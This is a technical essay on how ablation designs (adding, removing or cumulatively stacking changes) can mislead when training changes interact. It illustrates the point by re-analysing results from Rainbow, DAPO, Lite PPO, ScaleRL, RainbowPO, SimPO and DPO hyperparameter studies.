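An ablation is an experiment that adds, removes or replaces part of a recipe to see what that part contributes. Most published ablations of training changes follow one of three designs. A one-at-a-time ablation adds each change by itself to a baseline. A leave-one-out ablation removes each change by itself from the full recipe. A cumulative ablation adds changes to the baseline one after another, keeping the earlier ones.

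For $k$ changes, each design needs $k+1$ runs, while testing every combination needs $2^k$. With eight changes, that is 9 runs instead of 256. But each design measures a change in only one setting, either with no other changes, with all the others, or with those earlier in the list.

### What each design measures

In a hypothetical example, changes A and B each repair the same fault, which lowers the baseline's accuracy by 10 points. Changes C and D have no effect separately but raise accuracy by 10 points together.

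| Run | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 50 |
| First change alone | 60 | 50 |
| Second change alone | 60 | 50 |
| Both changes | 60 | 60 |

Each pair is worth 10 points, but the three designs divide those points very differently.

| Design | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the baseline | +10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost when removed from the pair | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
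| Cumulative, in alphabetical order | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

Suppose changes A and B each add 10 points alone, but still only 10 when used together. A developer who tests each addition separately would expect 20 points from using both. One who removes each separately from the full recipe would see no loss, conclude that both are useless, and lose 10 points by dropping them together. The developer can avoid this mistake by dropping one change and repeating the ablation before deciding about the other. Now suppose C and D add nothing alone but 10 points together. A developer who adds them separately would conclude that neither is worth having, and one who removes them separately would conclude that the pair is worth 20 points.

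The gains in a cumulative ablation table always add up to the total improvement because the intermediate scores cancel out, but each change's share depends on the order in which the changes are added. If either of two changes would give the full improvement alone, the one added first gets all the credit. Averaging each change's gain over every possible order gives its Shapley value, which doesn't depend on any single order but requires many more runs.

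With only two changes, adding each to the baseline and removing each from the full recipe covers all four combinations, so a developer who does both can compute the interaction contrast. In a larger recipe, the points lost by removing A from the full recipe, minus the points gained by adding A to the baseline, equal the sum of all interactions that involve A. If the two numbers differ by more than noise, A interacts with at least one other change, but the comparison does not identify which. If they agree, interactions may still have cancelled out, for example if A overlaps with B by 4 points and reinforces C by 4 points.

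Noise also affects the designs differently, because they reuse runs in different ways. A leave-one-out ablation compares every other run with the same full-recipe run. If that run scored a point too high by luck, every change looks a point more useful than it is. This is likely, because developers often choose the full recipe for having scored best. In a cumulative table, each intermediate run is used to calculate two neighbouring gains, so an unlucky score makes one change look worse and the next look better by the same amount.

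### Early evidence from Atari agents

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into these problems before they worked on language models. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN (Deep Q-Network), an algorithm that learns to play Atari video games by predicting future rewards. The paper compared agents by median score over 57 games, where 100% is human level.

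DQN scored 79%, and adding double Q-learning, which corrects overestimates of future reward, raised this to 117%. Added to double Q-learning alone, a dueling network, which estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action, raised the score to 151%. Prioritised replay, which revisits surprising experiences more often, raised it from 117% to 140%, so the dueling network looked like the better addition. The ranking reversed when components were removed from the full combination, which scored 223%. Removing prioritised replay caused one of the two largest drops, while removing the dueling network made no significant difference to the median.

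Some of the single-change scores came from earlier papers that used their own implementations, so the dueling network's 11-point lead is weak evidence. The drop in its gain from 34 points to no clear effect is harder to explain by differences in implementation.

Double Q-learning also mattered little in the full agent. Hessel and colleagues suggest that another component, which predicts a distribution of future rewards, was already counteracting the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to correct. That component limits its predictions to between −10 and +10, and actual returns were often above 10, so the agent without double Q-learning underestimated them. The two changes therefore probably corrected the same problem. Hessel and colleagues expected double Q-learning to matter more with a wider range.

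In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) repeated both designs on tasks that need less compute, with 100 runs per setting on four simple control problems and 10 on five miniature Atari games. Adding the prediction of a distribution of rewards to DQN alone sometimes lowered performance, as in the control problem Acrobot and the game Freeway. Removing it from the full agent sometimes raised performance, as in MountainCar and Seaquest. They still judged the full combination the best single choice across tasks. The component's value varied with both the task and the other components, and a median over many games can hide this variation. RainbowPO later took the same approach to preference tuning by combining published improvements.

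### DAPO's cumulative table

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known cumulative table in reinforcement learning for language models. The team started with GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, and measured each model's average accuracy over 32 runs of AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
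| GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| + soft penalty for long answers | 41 | +3 |
| + averaging the loss over tokens | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

Overlong filtering computes the loss without answers that hit the 20,480-token length limit. The soft penalty gradually lowers the reward over the last 4,096 tokens before that limit. Dynamic sampling discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, then refills the batch.

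The table adds the five changes in one of 120 possible orders, and each gain in the last column holds only with the earlier rows in place. The column therefore doesn't rank the changes, even though the gain from dynamic sampling is eight times the gain from token averaging. Before they raised the clipping limit, Yu and colleagues saw entropy collapse and the answers in some groups become nearly identical. Dynamic sampling would have discarded more groups in that recipe, so its gain might have been larger if it had been added first, or smaller if replacement groups were hard to find.

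Filtering and the soft penalty both address overly long answers, so the 6 points credited to filtering may depend partly on its being added first. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for an open-source implementation of DAPO, supports this suspicion. It reports that most experiments in the paper, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it overlaps with the length penalty. The table's plus signs are therefore misleading, because the developers switched filtering off somewhere between the second row and the last, and at least one reported gain includes the effect of that removal.

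The same documentation lists repeat runs for the last three rows.

| Recipe | Original (%) | Repeat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without token averaging or dynamic sampling | 41 | 44 |
| Without dynamic sampling | 42 | 50 |
| Full recipe | 50 | 52 |

Token averaging gained 1 point originally and 6 in the repeat, while dynamic sampling gained 8 and then 2. The order of the changes cannot explain the difference, because it was the same both times. The combined gain barely changed, from 9 points to 8. Most of the discrepancy comes from the middle run, as one would expect if that run were noisy, because a higher score there raises one gain and lowers the other. Software differences may also have contributed, since the lowest repeat run used different hardware and an older software version. The evidence for the combined gain is much stronger than the evidence for how much each change contributed.

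Researchers can also start with a full method and simplify it step by step. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) first removed clipping and probability ratios from GRPO, then also replaced the group-based advantage with the raw reward. They trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems.

| Model | GRPO | No clipping or ratios | Raw reward as well |
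|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 25.6 | 26.5 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3 | 38.3 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 20.1 | 20.2 | 19.0 |

The scores are averages over five English mathematics benchmarks. One of these has only 40 problems, so a single extra correct answer there raises the average by half a point, and the apparent benefit of removing clipping could easily be due to chance. The drop in score from using raw rewards is larger, at least for the Qwen models. However, it was measured in a recipe without clipping, and no run in the sequence keeps clipping and removes only the group-based advantage. The conclusion that clipping is unnecessary also depends on the rest of the recipe, because clipping has a larger effect when developers make many updates from each batch of answers.

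### Single changes and the choice of recipe

Many developers choose a recipe by testing each change separately. verl recommends modifying only one thing at a time because reinforcement learning software is still fragile. This is sensible advice for finding a bug, but following it leaves combinations of changes untested.

*NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a report from the Chinese company ZTE on training an 8-billion-parameter model, gives a recent example. Its GRPO baseline averaged 60.24 over 11 benchmarks. Removing the KL penalty gave 60.07, and making only one update per batch of answers gave 59.65. Sampling ten answers per prompt instead of five gave 61.11 but took about 70% more training time. In a separate test of data selection, training only on prompts with success rates below 50% raised the average to 60.74.

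Some combinations of these changes must interact. With one update per batch, the model being trained is the same one that wrote the answers, so the probability ratio is always 1 and clipping never applies. The clipping limit would therefore have no effect in that variant, even if it has one in the baseline.

Harder prompts and larger groups may reinforce each other. If all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 10%, the chance of this is 59% with five answers and 35% with ten. At a success rate of 50%, it is 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. Increasing the group size therefore makes many more hard prompts useful for training than medium-difficulty ones, so the gain from ten answers could exceed 0.87 points on the harder data. The report gives no score for the two changes together, and the calculation does not show how many points the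 additional useful prompts would be worth.

Liu and colleagues tested clipping, loss averaging, advantage normalisation and length filtering one at a time, and varied the models and training data more systematically. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version, which had only been pretrained, and an aligned version, which had been trained further. They built three training sets of 5,000 mathematics problems each, labelled easy, medium and hard, and tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks.

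Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 slowed the fall in entropy and raised accuracy in the aligned models. In the base models, the same change barely affected entropy and lowered accuracy. The best limit also depended on model size. The aligned 4B model did best at 1.32, the highest value tested, and the aligned 8B model did best at 1.28.

Liu and colleagues suggest that base models responded weakly partly because clipping was rare in them, affecting about 0.3% of tokens. This rarity explains a small effect more easily than a harmful one. Rare clipping may still matter if it falls on important tokens. In one of their examples, the limit of 1.2 mostly clipped connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new step in the reasoning. At 1.28, clipping shifted towards common function words such as "is" and "the".

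Averaging the loss over tokens showed the opposite pattern. With this method, the 8B base model learned faster and reached higher accuracy than with averaging within each answer first, especially on hard problems. On the aligned 8B model, averaging within answers did better in most settings. The proposed explanation is that an aligned model already reasons stably and gains nothing from weighting every token equally.

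| Change | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher upper clipping limit | Little change in entropy, lower accuracy | Slower fall in entropy, higher accuracy |
| Averaging over tokens (8B only) | Higher accuracy | Usually lower accuracy |

In both results, the effect of a training change depends on the starting model. This is also relevant to combining changes, because supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning are themselves parts of a recipe. A developer who chose the clipping limit on a base model and then added an alignment stage would have kept the wrong value. The experiment cannot show which stage is responsible, because the base and aligned versions differ in everything Qwen's developers did between them.

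The size of these effects is also uncertain, because the published configuration lists a single seed and the evidence is mainly smoothed learning curves. For aligned models, reinforcement learning improved accuracy by only about 2%, which leaves little room for differences between training changes. DAPO's results also do not fit the pattern neatly. DAPO started from a base model, where a higher clipping limit should not have helped, yet it gained 2 points from that change and only 1 from token averaging. However, its model was larger and older, and a single run per row is too little to establish a contradiction.

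### What Lite PPO's win implies

Liu and colleagues used these single tests to assemble Lite PPO, a recipe for base models with just two changes. It uses PPO's clipped loss without the second network that predicts rewards. The first change is to subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and the second is to average the loss over tokens.

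Lite PPO outperformed GRPO and DAPO on the base models. With the 4B model, it improved steadily, while the accuracy of the other two peaked and then collapsed. It also outperformed them with the 8B model on hard data. This suggests that adding more improvements to a recipe does not guarantee a better one.

The win over GRPO measures the joint benefit of the two changes but doesn't show whether they interact. In an invented example, GRPO scores 40 and Lite PPO scores 50. If each change alone scores 45, the gains add up. If each alone scores 50, the second change is redundant, and if each alone scores 40, neither works without the other. All three cases produce the same 10-point win. Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately but did not report a contrast from four matched runs.

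Beating DAPO also does not show that DAPO's components interfere with one another. Both recipes use token averaging, but DAPO differs in dividing by each group's own standard deviation, raising the clipping limit, penalising long answers and using dynamic sampling. Liu and colleagues had already found that the higher clipping limit lowered accuracy in base models and that the group's own standard deviation was the weaker choice. Those two findings could explain why DAPO loses even if the effects of its components simply add together. Showing interference would require runs that remove DAPO's components one at a time, and then in pairs.

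The comparison also favours Lite PPO because Liu and colleagues picked its two components for doing well on the same models and benchmarks used in the final comparison. DAPO's developers had tuned their recipe for a model four to eight times as large and for much longer answers. A test on a different model family would show whether the simpler recipe is better in general or better suited to these models.

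### ScaleRL and the two directions of ablation

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative comparison between adding and removing changes. In experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, the researchers first added changes to a baseline, combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then removed them one at a time.

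A score at a fixed moment mixes two things that a developer may want to know separately: how fast a recipe learns and how good it eventually gets. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each run. They held out 1,000 mathematics problems from the training set, and every 100 steps they measured the share of correct answers over 16 attempts per problem. The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off:

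$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{1/2}/C)^{b}}.$$

Here $C$ is the computation used so far, $R_0$ the starting pass rate and $R_{\max}$ the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{1/2}$ is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and a larger $b$ makes the curve steeper. The fit excludes roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is less regular.

The method predicted long runs well. For one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a fit to the first half gave a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the run levelled off. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data.

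In its first stage, the ScaleRL study trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per variant. The baseline resembled GRPO without a KL penalty and with DAPO's higher clipping limit. It became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its answers hit the length limit, so it could not be run much longer. In the second stage, the study started from the ScaleRL recipe and reverted one choice at a time, with 16,000 GPU-hours per run. It fitted a curve to the first half of each run and checked the prediction against the rest.

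| Change | Added to the baseline | Removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Similar ceiling |
| CISPO loss instead of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower learning |
| Dropping prompts with identical rewards | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Averaging over all tokens for a prompt | Highest ceiling of three options | Similar ceiling |
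| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation | About the same as two alternatives | Similar ceiling |

"Similar" here means within 0.02. Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times. The fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way, which they rounded up to an error margin of 0.02. The gain of 0.09 from higher precision is more than four times that margin. But the margin comes from repeated runs of a stable recipe, and fits to shorter, less stable runs probably vary more.

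The precision change uses 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, which reduces the numerical mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. The ratio $\rho_t$ divides a probability from one by a probability from the other, so numerical errors in either enter the loss directly.

CISPO caps the ratio and uses it as a fixed weight on the token's gradient, so a token with a large ratio still contributes where PPO-style clipping would remove its gradient. CISPO and higher precision plausibly fix part of the same problem. With CISPO, errors in the ratio may do less damage, and with accurate ratios, DAPO's loss may work well enough. Khatri and colleagues support the second half of this explanation when they write that higher precision brings large gains with GRPO and DAPO losses by reducing numerical instability.

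In the first stage, higher precision alone gave a fitted ceiling of 0.61, the same as the full ScaleRL recipe. If both fits are right, the remaining changes added nothing to the ceiling once precision was increased, although several had raised it when tested separately.

Removing higher precision and CISPO from ScaleRL together would test whether they are substitutes. If the ceiling fell sharply, they would be; otherwise, some other part of ScaleRL would be compensating. The published leave-one-out runs cannot show which is true because each reverts only one choice.

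The difference in training budget could also explain the different results. With the published values for ScaleRL, $C_{1/2}$ = 2,542 GPU-hours and $b$ = 1.92, the curve reaches 70% of its total gain after 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000. Fitting a ceiling to a short run therefore requires a large extrapolation, and a change that only speeds up or steadies early learning could look as if it raises the ceiling. The two stages differ in both the budget and the other changes present, so it is hard to attribute the different results to interactions alone.

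Existing data could partly separate the two explanations. Khatri and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so the first 4,000 GPU-hours of a long run are equivalent to a short run. Refitting the leave-one-out curves to only those hours would equalise the budgets. If removing higher precision still made no difference, the other components would be the more likely cause.

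### The case for keeping redundant components

Khatri and colleagues kept all the components, including those whose removal left the ceiling unchanged, partly for learning speed. To compare speeds, they set every recipe's ceiling to the average and refitted the steepness, which was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If both curves had the same halfway point, the recipe with DAPO's loss would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its total gain.

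"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" also argues that a component that looks redundant in one recipe can be decisive in another. Removing higher precision from ScaleRL lowered performance on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, but made little difference on the 8B model. CISPO is also easier to tune than DAPO's loss. It gave similar results with caps of 4, 5 and 8, whereas the performance ceiling of DAPO's loss depended noticeably on its clipping limit. A developer who replaces CISPO with DAPO's loss might therefore need extra tuning to match CISPO's performance.

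The argument is strong for these two components because each has direct evidence beyond the leave-one-out runs on the small model. It is weaker for the others, where the experiments mostly show a similar ceiling and a small difference in speed. Keeping a low-overhead component in case it helps is reasonable, but each one adds a setting that may interact with future changes. A developer who wants a simpler recipe would learn more from removing several apparently redundant components at once, because the leave-one-out runs cannot show the effect of removing them together.

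### Conflicting results on advantage normalisation

Liu and colleagues found that how a recipe scales advantages matters a great deal, while Khatri and colleagues found that it hardly matters. Both chose the same method, which subtracts the mean reward for each prompt and divides by a standard deviation for the whole batch.

Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation clearly outperformed dividing by each group's own when training base models. They also subtracted the batch mean and tested training with and without the division. On easy data, training was more stable without it, because rewards quickly became almost identical and dividing by their tiny standard deviation produced very large updates. On hard data, the division made little difference. Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing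 at all. All three performed about equally, with the batch version marginally ahead. Switching the full recipe back to the group's standard deviation changed the performance ceiling by no more than the margin of error.

The optimiser explains part of the second result. Khatri and colleagues used AdamW and no KL penalty, so dividing a whole batch by one number changed little. Two of their three options were therefore nearly equivalent, and only the third, dividing by each group's own standard deviation, changes the prompts' relative weights.

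ScaleRL permanently drops any prompt that the model has answered correctly at least 90% of the time, which removes many of the prompts that this reweighting affects most. A leave-one-out test inside ScaleRL would therefore understate the effect of normalisation in a recipe without the filter. The filter cannot fully explain the small difference between the normalisation options, because they also differed little in the short first-stage runs, which did not use it.

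The starting models differed too. Khatri and colleagues fine-tuned their model on reasoning examples before reinforcement learning, whereas the clearest effects in the other study appeared in base models. The measurements may also differ in what they detect. A collapse late in training is obvious in a learning curve, but a recipe that only learns a little less steadily can reach the same fitted ceiling. Separating these explanations would require testing at least two ways of dividing the advantage, each with and without the prompt filter, on both a base model and a fine-tuned one, which neither study did.

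## Pairs of changes tested in preference tuning

A few preference-tuning studies have tested all four combinations of two changes. The main early example is RainbowPO (Zhao et al.), which tested components of DPO variants both alone and with length normalisation.

### RainbowPO's components and test

Zhao and colleagues compared more than ten methods derived from DPO and sorted their differences into seven components.

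| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Length normalisation | Averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens |
| Link function | Replaces the logistic loss, for example with a squared one |
| Home advantage | Subtracts a constant margin |
| Reference policy | Drops the reference model or mixes it with a margin |
| Contextual scaling | Gives a larger logit to pairs the reference model finds predictable |
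| Rejection sampling | Changes how the pairs of answers are selected |
| SFT loss | Adds a term that raises the probability of preferred answers |

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote five answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public collection, and a reward model scored them. The best and worst answers formed a pair, and training usually made three passes over these pairs. They tested the tuned models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the tuned model's answer if both were equally long. They used two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which agree with human preferences about equally often (68.5% and 67.5%).

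When they added a component, they searched mainly over the settings it affects most and kept their earlier choices. This greedy tuning saves many runs but can miss settings that work well only in combination.

Zhao and colleagues called the components mathematically orthogonal because the components alter different parts of the loss, but found them "not empirically independent".

### Opposite contrasts under two judges

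The clearest case is reference mixing, which combines DPO's reference model with SimPO's constant margin. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Recipe | GPT-4 judge (%) | Llama judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO baseline | 41.88 | 57.78 |
| Length normalisation | 44.27 | 61.37 |
| Reference mixing | 40.18 | 60.67 |
| Both | 47.45 | 61.91 |
| Interaction contrast | +4.88 | −2.35 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, mixing loses 1.70 points on its own but gains 3.18 when added to length normalisation. With Llama judging the same four models, mixing gains 2.89 points on its own and only 0.54 when added to length normalisation. The effect of mixing therefore appears to reverse under GPT-4, while the two changes appear to overlap partly under Llama. The measuring scale does not explain this disagreement, because the interaction is still positive under GPT-4 and negative under Llama in log-odds.

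Both judges rank the combination first and length normalisation second among the four recipes, and they differ only on the order of the other two. A contrast depends much more on the choice of judge than a ranking does, because it subtracts out most of what the judges agree on.

Zhao and colleagues tested three other components in the same way.

| Component paired with length normalisation | Contrast, GPT-4 judge | Contrast, Llama judge |
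|---|---|---|
| Contextual scaling | +2.39 | −1.77 |
| Rejection sampling | −2.04 | −1.42 |
| Home advantage | −1.32 | −1.61 |

They did not test the link function with length normalisation or the SFT loss without it, so those pairs have no contrast.

The reported standard errors for length-controlled win rates under the GPT-4 judge are between 0.70 and 0.80. If the four runs were independent, a contrast would have a standard error of about 1.5. The +4.88 for reference mixing is more than three times this standard error, while the −2.04 for rejection sampling is not much larger than it. If the standard errors under the Llama judge are similar, none of that judge's contrasts reaches two standard errors. These estimates probably overstate the noise from the choice of questions, since all models answered the same 805. But they leave out variation between training runs, because Zhao and colleagues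 did not repeat any run with a new seed.

The two judges' contrasts for reference mixing differ by 7.2 points (standard error about 2.1). A lucky training run would probably have raised a model's score under both judges, so the gap more likely reflects a difference in what the judges prefer. The paper reports that mixing gains 1.59 points with length normalisation and 0.04 without, but these figures average four measures (length-controlled and raw win rates under each judge), which hides the disagreement between the judges.

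The effect of rejection sampling at least has the same sign under both judges, as the paper's account of the interaction suggests. But both judges scored the same training runs, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. On raw win rates, the contrasts shrink to −0.62 and +0.02.

### Settings that changed along with the components

In these tables, adding length normalisation also meant raising $\beta$ and the learning rate, as noted earlier, although Zhao and colleagues write that they kept the learning rate fixed. The contrasts therefore measure how each component interacts with all three changes together. The mixing constants, however, are the same with and without length normalisation. If Zhao and colleagues chose them for the length-normalised loss, mixing alone might have scored better with different constants.

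The warm-up, the period over which the learning rate rises to its peak, also affects the comparison. The baseline warmed up over 10% of training. With a 150-step warm-up, DPO scored 43.65 instead of 41.88, a gain of 1.77 points, which is larger than the gain from any component by itself except length normalisation.

The recipe with length normalisation and contextual scaling shows an even larger jump. It scored 45.92 in the pairwise test, but 50.52 when Zhao and colleagues removed reference mixing from the full RainbowPO recipe, which seems to leave the same recipe with the 150-step warm-up. Either the warm-up interacts strongly with contextual scaling or scores vary by several points from run to run. The second explanation is plausible because UltraFeedback has roughly 60,000 prompts, so with a batch size of 128, which is common for this data, a warm-up of 10% of three passes would last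 about 140 steps. In that case, the two warm-ups were nearly identical, and most of the 4.6-point difference would be noise.

### Which of RainbowPO's claims hold up

The full RainbowPO recipe, which combines length normalisation, reference mixing and contextual scaling, outperformed DPO with the adjusted warm-up. It scored 51.66 against DPO's 43.65 under GPT-4, and 63.94 against 60.13 under Llama.

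Length normalisation also helped both on its own and in the full recipe, if one counts its new settings as part of the change. Adding it to the baseline raised the score under both judges, and removing it from the full recipe lowered the score by 6.0 points under GPT-4 and 6.5 under Llama, the largest drop under each judge.

The results do not support the claim that every component is necessary. Removing reference mixing lowered the score by 1.14 points with GPT-4 as the judge, about one standard error, and raised it by 0.70 with Llama as the judge. The evidence that components interact is mixed, because one contrast clearly exceeds the noise from the choice of questions but its sign depends on the judge.

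RainbowPO's lead over SimPO depends on how long the models are trained. After one pass over the data, RainbowPO scored 48.08 and SimPO 47.96 with GPT-4 as the judge, and SimPO was slightly ahead with Llama as the judge. After three passes, RainbowPO led by about 3 points with both judges. Zhao and colleagues could not explain why RainbowPO gained more from extra passes. On this evidence, a developer who trains for only one pass has little reason to prefer RainbowPO to SimPO.

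### Length normalisation and a margin added to DPO

In an appendix to the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues tested whether SimPO's two main ingredients, length normalisation and a margin, also improve DPO. In the Mistral-Base setting, they fine-tuned a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model on example conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback's existing answers. In the Mistral-Instruct setting, they started from a publicly released chat model, used it to generate new answers, and ranked them with a reward model.

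The appendix tests these ingredients with DPO's reference model in place. An ablation elsewhere in the paper removes them from SimPO, which has no reference model. The two experiments together cover six of the eight possible combinations. Scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reference model | Length normalisation | Margin | Mistral-Base (%) | Mistral-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
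| Yes | No | No | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| No | Yes | No | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| No | No | Yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |

Adding length normalisation to DPO raised the win rate by 5.9 points in the Base setting but lowered it by 5.1 in the Instruct setting. The reported standard deviations are about 1 and 1.3 points respectively, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the reversal.

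Meng and colleagues attribute the difference between the Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct results to length bias in the data. DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so long answers produce larger updates. If preferred answers are usually longer, the model can reduce the loss by making long answers more likely, whether or not they are better. Averaging over tokens removes much of this incentive. The data for Mistral-Base had a strong length bias, while the preferred and rejected answers for Mistral-Instruct were of similar length, so averaging had less bias to correct.

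DPO's reference model already provides some of the effect of length normalisation. Meng and colleagues found that the correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with it. This may be why, in the Instruct setting, length normalisation raised SimPO's score by 13 points but did not help DPO.

The explanation accounts better for the lack of a benefit than for a loss of 5 points. The two settings also differ in their starting models and in the source of the answers. However, length normalisation helped in RainbowPO, where the data also came from the model's own answers, as in the Instruct setting. Poor tuning could have contributed too, since the appendix does not list the $\beta$ used with length normalisation. Training one model on two sets of pairs that differ only in length bias would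 be a more direct test.

Adding the margin to DPO barely raised its score in the Base setting and lowered it by 3.8 points in the Instruct setting, while removing the margin from SimPO lowered its score by 4.7 points in Base and 1.2 in Instruct. This fits the earlier algebra, in which DPO's reference model already supplies a margin. But these six runs are not enough to compute any interaction contrast, because every contrast between two of the three choices needs either DPO with both ingredients or SimPO with neither, and both combinations are missing. Running those two in each setting would complete the design.

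Researchers still use length-normalised DPO despite the mixed results. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) adopts it as the standard loss, citing work by Lambert and colleagues in which it outperformed the original DPO.

### Preference losses crossed with data and model size

Meng and colleagues also provide a case where gains roughly added up. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs ranked by one reward model and then on pairs ranked by a stronger one.

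| Loss | Original ranking (%) | Stronger ranking (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | +7.9 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | +9.0 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | +1.0 |

For DPO and SimPO, the contrast is only 1.1 points, well within the noise, even though Meng and colleagues also gave SimPO a new $\beta$ and margin for the new data. A developer could have predicted the result of using SimPO with better rankings by adding the separate gains. This would have failed for KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs, because KTO gained 6.9 points less than DPO from the better rankings.

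*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared losses across sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All four runs below used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.

| Loss | 3 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.00 | 83.85 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 85.82 |

SimPO trails by 9.1 points in the smaller model and leads by 2.0 in the larger one, a contrast of about +11. Li attributes the reversal to model size. However, Li used unusual SimPO settings, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, which require a gap of 5 between the two answers' average log-probabilities. The required gap was at most 0.8 in the four main settings of the SimPO paper. At a gap of 5, the average token in the preferred answer is about 150 times as likely as in the rejected one, so training keeps widening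 the gap long after an ordinary SimPO run would have slowed. This may harm a small model more than a large one.

The results also depend on the scoring method, because much of what Li measured is how well models follow an answer format. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under the strict format rule but 62.9% under a more flexible one. At 7B, SimPO beat SFT by 9.4 points under the strict rule, but the gap was less than 1 point under the flexible rule.

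Li also tested 20 preference losses, DPO and 19 alternatives, training a 1.5B model five times with each. After correction for multiple comparisons, none significantly beat DPO. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so five runs per loss could reliably detect only differences of several points. A software error also kept the data order the same for every seed, and for 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended at the same training loss. The results are good evidence against large gains from changing the loss alone, but they cannot exclude gains of 1 or 2 points, and they do not cover combinations of changes.

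### Learning rate and beta

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested DPO's two main settings, the learning rate and $\beta$, together. They crossed three values of each on Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and added settings for sizes that seemed to need them. They then repeated the grid shared by all sizes on a second preference dataset.

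At 4 billion parameters, the best configuration would win an estimated 84.5% of comparisons with the worst, and the worst configurations made the model worse than it was after SFT.

Configurations that worked well on small models often worked badly on large ones. On chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine shared configurations correlated positively between the 0.6B and 1.7B models (0.70) and among the three larger models (0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between those two groups was negative. Mahadik and colleagues also took the best configuration for one dataset and applied it to the other. It was still the best of the nine at 0.6B, but the worst at 8B and 14B.

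Each configuration had only one training seed, and some of the best values lay at the edge of the grid. Even so, the results imply that findings from a pairwise test at one fixed learning rate and $\beta$ may not hold for another model or dataset. RainbowPO's comparisons all use one model, one set of prompts and one benchmark.

The best learning rate for chat can also harm other abilities, depending on the model. When Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's learning rate from $4\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ on Llama 3, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 38.8 to 53.7, but its GSM8K score fell from 77.9 to 57.4. On Gemma 2, raising the rate from $6\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ changed both scores by about a point or less. Adding an SFT loss to SimPO on Llama 3 had the opposite effect, lowering AlpacaEval from 53.7 to 41.4 and raising GSM8K from 55.7 to 64.1. A researcher who measured only chat quality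 would have rejected the SFT loss and missed the gain on GSM8K.

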